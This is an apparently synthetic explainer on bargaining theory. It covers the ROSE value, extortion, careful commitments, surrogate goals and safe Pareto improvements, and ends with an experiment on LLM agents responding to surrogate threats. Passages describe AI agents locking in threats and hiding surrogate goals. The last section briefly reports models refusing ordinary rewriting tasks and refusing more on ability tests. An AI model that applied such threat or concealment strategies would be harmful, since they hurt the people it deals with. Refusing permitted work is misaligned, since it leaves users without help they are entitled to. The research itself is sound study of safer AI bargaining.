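In the example game, Alice has no act to choose, and the most Bob can get for himself is 40, so v = 100 − 40 = 60. When Bob moves first, he can extract only his own payoff from each act, because Alice has no response that would raise the total. He gets the most by working for himself, so w = 40. The formula gives Alice (100 + 60 − 40)/2 = 60 and Bob 40, as before.

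The formula has the same form as the one for the CoCo value, with v − w in place of δ. This substitution matters when one player gains the power to harm the other. Suppose Alice could destroy 1,000 of Bob's payoff whatever he did. Using this power would lower both the most he could get for himself and the total by 1,000, so the amount she could extract would stay the same.

The mathematical support is weaker when both players act than when only Bob does. Diffractor later extended the uniqueness proof to two active players, but found the axioms it required less obvious and was not entirely satisfied with them.

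### When the disagreement point drops out

Without side payments, the ROSE value becomes a rule for choosing a point on the Pareto frontier. Each side's best payoff is the most it can get while the other side gets at least its fallback. A ROSE point is a frontier outcome where both sides fall equally short of their best payoffs, using the frontier's slope at that point as the exchange rate between their utilities.

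Suppose the frontier is a straight line from (10, 5) to (0, 6), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The first side can get at most 10 and the second at most 6. Along this line, the first side gives up 10 units for every unit the second side gains. The ROSE point is (5, 5.5), because there the first side is 5 short of its best payoff and the second is 0.5 short, which is also worth 5 at that rate.

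Now let the second side find a way to push the first side down to −100 if talks fail.

| Disagreement point | Nash solution | ROSE point |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (10, 5) | (5, 5.5) |
| (−100, 0) | (0, 6) | (5, 5.5) |

The Nash solution moves from one end of the frontier to the other, but the ROSE point stays the same because the best payoffs are still 10 and 6.

The disagreement point affects the ROSE point only when it limits what a side could demand. If the first side's fallback rises to 4, the second side can no longer ask for 6, because that would leave the first side with 0. The second side's best payoff is now 5.6, and the ROSE point moves to (7, 5.3). An outside option worth 4 would have left the split unchanged.

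ROSE points are closely linked to flipping a coin over who decides. The winner of the toss picks their favourite outcome, though the loser can still walk away and take the fallback. Here the result is (10, 5) or (0, 6), which averages to (5, 5.5). That average lies on the frontier in this example, but when it lies below the frontier, both sides can do better than the toss. Every ROSE point gives both sides at least what they could expect from the toss. Nash's solution doesn't guarantee this. In this example it picks (10, 5), which gives the second side less than 5.5. Diffractor suggests using the coin toss as a practical test of any deal. The toss also gives people no reason to lie about which outcome they like best.

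However, some bargaining problems have several ROSE points. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 10) through (8, 8) to (10, 0). Then (5, 8.75), (8, 8) and (8.75, 5) are all ROSE points. All three are at least as good for both sides as the coin toss, which gives (5, 5), but the sides still have to agree on one of them. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which point to choose, and improving the disagreement point with each round so that less remains in dispute. This is plausible, but Diffractor hasn't proved that it works, and a stubborn player could still hold out in the last round.

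### Bakers and extortionists

Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that Alice values at $3. He can give it to her or throw it away, and he gains nothing either way, so under the ROSE value Alice pays him a cent. If he phones her before baking, she has to cover the $1 he would spend on ingredients, so she pays him $1.01. If she has only a 50% chance of wanting bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 on the days when she does. Bob can recover his costs, but he makes almost no profit. He has the same problem in the main example, where cooperation adds 40 to the total and Alice keeps all of it.

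Real bakers make a profit because they give bread only to people who pay. So far, Bob's actions couldn't depend on whether Alice paid. Suppose now that he can commit to a policy of giving her bread only if she pays. If he moves first, he can charge the full $3. If Alice moves first, she pays nothing. The average of the two cases is $1.50 each, which is an ordinary equal split.

Unfortunately, the same power also helps extortionists. Applied to the main example, the ROSE formula gives these results:

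| What Bob can commit to | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No policy that depends on payment | 60 | 40 |
| The jointly best act if she pays, working for himself if she doesn't | 40 | 60 |
| The jointly best act if she pays, harming her if she doesn't | −20 | 120 |

In the last row, Bob can demand 180 if he moves first. That would leave Alice with 80 − 180 = −100, the same as she gets if he harms her, and Bob with 200. If Alice moves first, Bob gets 40, so his average is 120, which is more than the 115 he gets in Nash's threat game. The formula treats a price and a ransom alike because both depend on making the alternative to payment worse for Alice. So (60, 40) is the right ROSE value only if Bob can't make his actions depend on what Alice pays.

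Diffractor recognised that conditional threats still work, but argued that the threatener's benefit is proportional to what he gains when the victim complies, not to the harm threatened. This is true when the threat depends on what the victim does, not on what she pays. Suppose Alice can graze sheep on her field, which gives her 60 and Bob nothing, or open the field to him, which gives her 10 and him 30. Bob can set a free trap that costs her 100, but only if she grazes sheep. If he moves first, he sets the trap and gets 30. If she moves first, he gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the trap is worth 15 to him, and would be worth no more if it cost her 1,000. The CoCo value would give him 40.

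A good rule may need to count some conditional threats. Someone who locks up their gold and promises to fight off burglars also makes an act less attractive to someone else, and few people would want a bargaining rule that let burglars disregard that. A better rule would have to distinguish extortion from defence and ordinary prices, and the payoffs alone may not be enough to do so. Diffractor reported in a later comment that a first attempt at a stronger rule was also vulnerable to conditional threats, and that a second attempt provably avoids them but still needs a lot of work.

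## The view that the harm should be removed and the split left alone

In a third approach, threats can remain profitable, but Alice and Bob change what happens when a deal fails so that nobody gets hurt. Bob can still earn 115 from his power to hurt Alice, as in Nash's threat game. Most of this work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, and people associated with it.

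### Why failed deals matter

In Nash's threat game the players always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat. The Center expects AI agents to do worse, because they may be able to commit before they know what others have done. In an example from its research agenda, each of two AIs can lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to check what the other has locked in. Both may commit before either sees the other's demand, and then no deal is possible.

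One remedy is to make commitments that leave room for compromise. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, calls these "careful commitments". He starts from a version of Chicken in which each agent decides whether to commit to a threat. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. If both do, they carry out their threats and lose 10 each.

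This game has three equilibria, so it is hard to say what the agents should expect from it. Clifton suggests using the mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. With these payoffs, each agent commits one time in ten, they crash one time in 100, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1, which makes (−0.1, −0.1) the disagreement point. An agent can then bind itself to carry out its threat if the other refuses a particular compromise that is better than −0.1 for both, and not otherwise.

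Outside a crash the payoffs add up to 0, so such a compromise could give an agent anything between −0.1 and 0.1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each agent 0, since their positions are identical. But suppose one agent thinks the other would lose only 5 in a crash. It would then calculate the other's expected payoff as −0.2 and demand 0.05 for itself, while the other insists on 0. Together they demand 0.05 more than is available, and since both have committed, they crash and each lose 10. In less symmetric games, they could also crash because one uses the Nash solution and the other uses Kalai–Smorodinsky. Clifton calls the scheme brittle for these reasons, and suggests committing to a longer procedure, such as alternating offers, instead of a single proposal.

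### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that threats target it instead of what the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. In Baumann's example, from *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice is afraid that Bob will threaten to kill her, so she makes herself care intensely about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob then threatens to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, the sphere exists but she is still alive.

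Burnt money can serve the same purpose in the example game. Alice has an AI agent negotiate for her and builds it to treat Bob's burning 10 of his own money exactly like the harm. Bob can now threaten to work for himself and burn 10 unless she pays. Carrying out either threat would leave him with 30, and the agent responds to both in the same way, so the deal stays at (−15, 115).

| What Bob threatens | Deal | Failed deal | Average if 1 deal in 10 fails |
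|---|---|---|---|
| To harm Alice | (−15, 115) | (−100, 30) | (−23.5, 106.5) |
| To burn 10 of his money | (−15, 115) | (20, 30) | (−11.5, 106.5) |

Alice gains 12 on average and Bob loses nothing. She is still much worse off than if threats didn't affect the split, in which case she would have 38 at the same failure rate. The surrogate goal recovers about a fifth of what she loses to Bob's threat, and it recovers nothing if deals never fail.

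Bob does equally well with either threat, so he needs a small reason to switch from the harm. In Clifton's illustration, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out a threat against the true goal and 1.9 by carrying out one against the surrogate. Similarly, Alice's agent could respond just as strongly if Bob burned only 9. His fallback would rise to 31 and the deal would shift to (−15.5, 115.5). With one failure in ten, the averages would be about −12 for Alice and 107 for Bob, so both would do better than under the original threat.

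A large inducement would be a mistake because it would attract threats that Bob would not otherwise make. Suppose a court would fine him 120 for harming Alice. The harm would then cost him more than it costs her, so he would gain nothing by threatening it, and they would settle at (40, 60). But burning money is legal, and if Alice's agent still treated it like the harm, Bob would get 115. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal to be neither more nor less attractive to threaten than the original. If it made threats less profitable, threateners might punish people for adopting it by attacking the original goal.

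This balance is hard to get right if Alice doesn't know how much Bob fears the court. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists such private information as one of two key obstacles. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much carrying out each threat would harm him, for instance by damaging his reputation.

Bob also has to believe that the agent will respond to burnt money as it would to the harm. Suppose Alice can refuse to pay, and Bob may then back down and accept (40, 60). If he has threatened the harm, she should refuse only if the chance that he backs down is above about 61%. If he has threatened to burn money, she should always refuse, because she gets at least 20 by refusing and −15 by paying. If Bob suspects that the agent shares Alice's view of burnt money, he will go back to threatening the harm. So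 the agent must put the same weight on both, and Bob must be able to check that it does.

Baumann thinks this may be easier for AI systems than for people, because others might be able to simulate them. A surrogate goal invites threats, so an agent that already has one has a reason to hide it. It is therefore easier to announce the change before making it. If Bob doesn't believe the announcement, he threatens the harm as before, and Alice is no worse off than without the surrogate goal.

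An agent that truly cares about burnt money might protect itself by adopting a second surrogate goal, then a third. Clifton points out that each new goal has to be slightly more tempting to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away far more than it planned. Baumann proposes that the agent commit to making no further changes, though he isn't sure how best to do this.

### Safe Pareto improvements

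A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) ask whether people who send representatives to play a game for them can agree to replace the default instruction, which is to play as well as possible, with others that are sure to leave nobody worse off.

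"Safe" means that nobody has to predict how the representatives would have played. Alice doesn't need to know whether her agent will pay. If it pays, the outcome is the same with or without the surrogate goal. If it refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the surrogate goal means she gets 20 instead of −100, while Bob still gets 30.

Simulated conflict works similarly. In Clifton's example, two countries dispute a territory that they can't divide. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, the first country has a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 20. On average, they would get 50 and 10 from war. If they let a trusted simulator draw the winner with the same odds, they would get 70 and 30. Each country keeps the chance of winning that its army gave it, and both avoid the damage of war.

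The Center's main argument for such schemes is that they don't require the parties to agree on a fair split, and careful commitments fail when the parties can't agree on one. But the parties do have to agree on the simulator. Countries often have private information about their own strength and reasons to exaggerate it, which Clifton counts among the most plausible explanations for war between rational states. Simulated conflict is therefore hardest to arrange in some of the disputes where it would be most useful.

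### The default takes over as the disagreement point

The effect of a safe Pareto improvement depends on the default it is compared with. If Bob would otherwise threaten the harm and Alice would pay, the improvement preserves his 115. If Alice's agent would otherwise ignore all threats, and Bob knew this, they would settle at (40, 60), and the surrogate goal would improve nothing. Someone who thinks that threats shouldn't count, as under the ROSE value, will object to the first default, and the definition of a safe Pareto improvement doesn't resolve that objection.

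Oesterheld describes a related problem, which he calls a justification gap. The theory shows that delegating with a surrogate goal is better than delegating without one, but Alice has other options. She could order her agent never to pay more than 40, and if Bob learned of this before committing, she would get 40 instead of −15. To choose between that order and a surrogate goal, she has to estimate how Bob would react, the kind of prediction that safe Pareto improvements were supposed to make unnecessary.

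She could also do both, since a surrogate goal makes refusal less dangerous. But then Bob has to worry that she refuses because of the surrogate goal. The Center compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. As a safeguard, it proposes participation independence, which means that an agent should make the same demands as if the other side had declined to take part in the improvement. Bob then loses nothing in the bargaining by joining.

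This condition may not be strict enough. An agent might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but only because it expected the other side to take part. If it had known the other side would not, it would have demanded 50%. The agent meets the condition, but the prospect of a safer conflict has still raised its demand. Some researchers want to rule this out too, but the Center considers the case for the stricter condition less clear.

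The parties also have to choose among rival improvements. After a failed deal, Alice would like to replace (−100, 30) with (20, 30). Bob could propose that he work for himself without burning anything while Alice pays him 60, which gives (−40, 100). Each proposal is better than the harm for at least one side and worse for neither. If each side insists on its own proposal, they end up at (−100, 30), which becomes the disagreement point for a second round of bargaining.

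### When both sides would take part

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for computer programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. The first slot gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

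Each program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their default plans. For example, if each assistant would by default insist on its own principal's favourite slot, the meeting would fail. Each program then lists the better outcomes it would accept, and this list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, both programs use a fixed rule to pick an outcome from the overlap; otherwise, they follow their default plans.

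DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, neither side expects to lose by accepting improvements up to the point where each gets the least it could get in any efficient outcome. In the example, that point is 1 each, the same as in the third slot. An assistant willing to settle for 1 can still hold out for 3 against a program that would concede it, because the assistant's list can depend on which program it faces.

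The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Both sides submit their programs at the same time, and each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Indifferent players choose to renegotiate. Most importantly, players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center defends this last assumption by arguing that an agent can withhold the safer outcome from anyone who bargains harder because of it, which removes the reason to bargain harder. But it admits that the published algorithm offers that outcome unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

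The guarantee would do little for Alice even if all the assumptions held. In one efficient outcome, Bob does the jointly best act and she pays him 180, which leaves her with −100. So her worst efficient outcome is no better for her than the harm. The guarantee is more useful when people can't pay each other, as in the scheduling game, or when a conflict would be worse than giving the other side everything it wants.

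### Token games

Surrogate goals require a way to check what an agent cares about. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids this requirement by using only promises that others can later check were kept. In its example, two countries dispute part of a seaway, and each can claim it by announcement or with its navy. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, they fight and get −10 each. Either country could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but would do better to claim only the disputed part, whatever the other did.

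Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper instead of acting. They have agreed in advance what to do for each pair of answers, including outcomes that neither would have brought about alone. If the first country writes "navy" and the second writes "announcement", they hold a lottery that gives the first country the whole seaway with a probability of two thirds, for payoffs of (8, −1), and otherwise gives it to the second. The average payoffs are (5, 2), compared with (5, 0) in the original game. If both write "navy", they go to war only some of the time.

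The agreed outcomes are meant to keep the strategic structure of the original game by turning a payoff of v into 0.6v + 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players ignore options that are always worse for them and play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, each country writes down what it would otherwise have done, and neither ends up worse off. The second assumption is reasonable for ideal players, but real governments might write "navy" more readily if it no longer meant certain war.

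In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested how often such improvements exist in 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs. Each player had three to nine options.

| Method | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| Giving representatives different goals | 6.4% |
| Giving representatives different goals, with payments | 12.1% |
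| Token games | 9.0% |
| Token games with money burning | 10.6% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% |

Payments make a big difference, but only one player can gain in 71% of the games where token games with payments work. Random payoffs are also a weak guide to real disputes, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also treat the choice among improvements as a bargaining problem, with the original game as the disagreement point. They looked at games in which both players could gain but preferred different improvements. In token games with payments, when one player got their favourite improvement, the other received on average only 9% of their own largest possible gain. Under the Nash solution, players averaged 62%. When the players gave their representatives different goals and couldn't pay each other, these averages were 46% and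 82%. So although payments make improvements easier to find, they also make it harder for the players to agree on one.

### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to a surrogate threat as they would to a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, which the model should ignore.

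The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary threat, and then asks for a response to the rewritten version in a fresh context.
- A variant of this procedure uses a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

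The procedure uses a fresh context so that the model doesn't know the threat is harmless to its user. A model that knew this might be less inclined to give in, just as Alice would be tempted to refuse.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step procedure was almost as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 scenarios.

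The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios, money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, and a model that had learned the surrogate goal too broadly might waste effort trying to save it. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when they didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on general ability tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same.

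The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current models would do. The set-up was also favourable in some ways. Some models were inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement, so the researchers changed the prompt to get more varied behaviour. They tested only the target's responses, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a real business facing negative advertising could run advertisements of its own. It isn't obvious what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.
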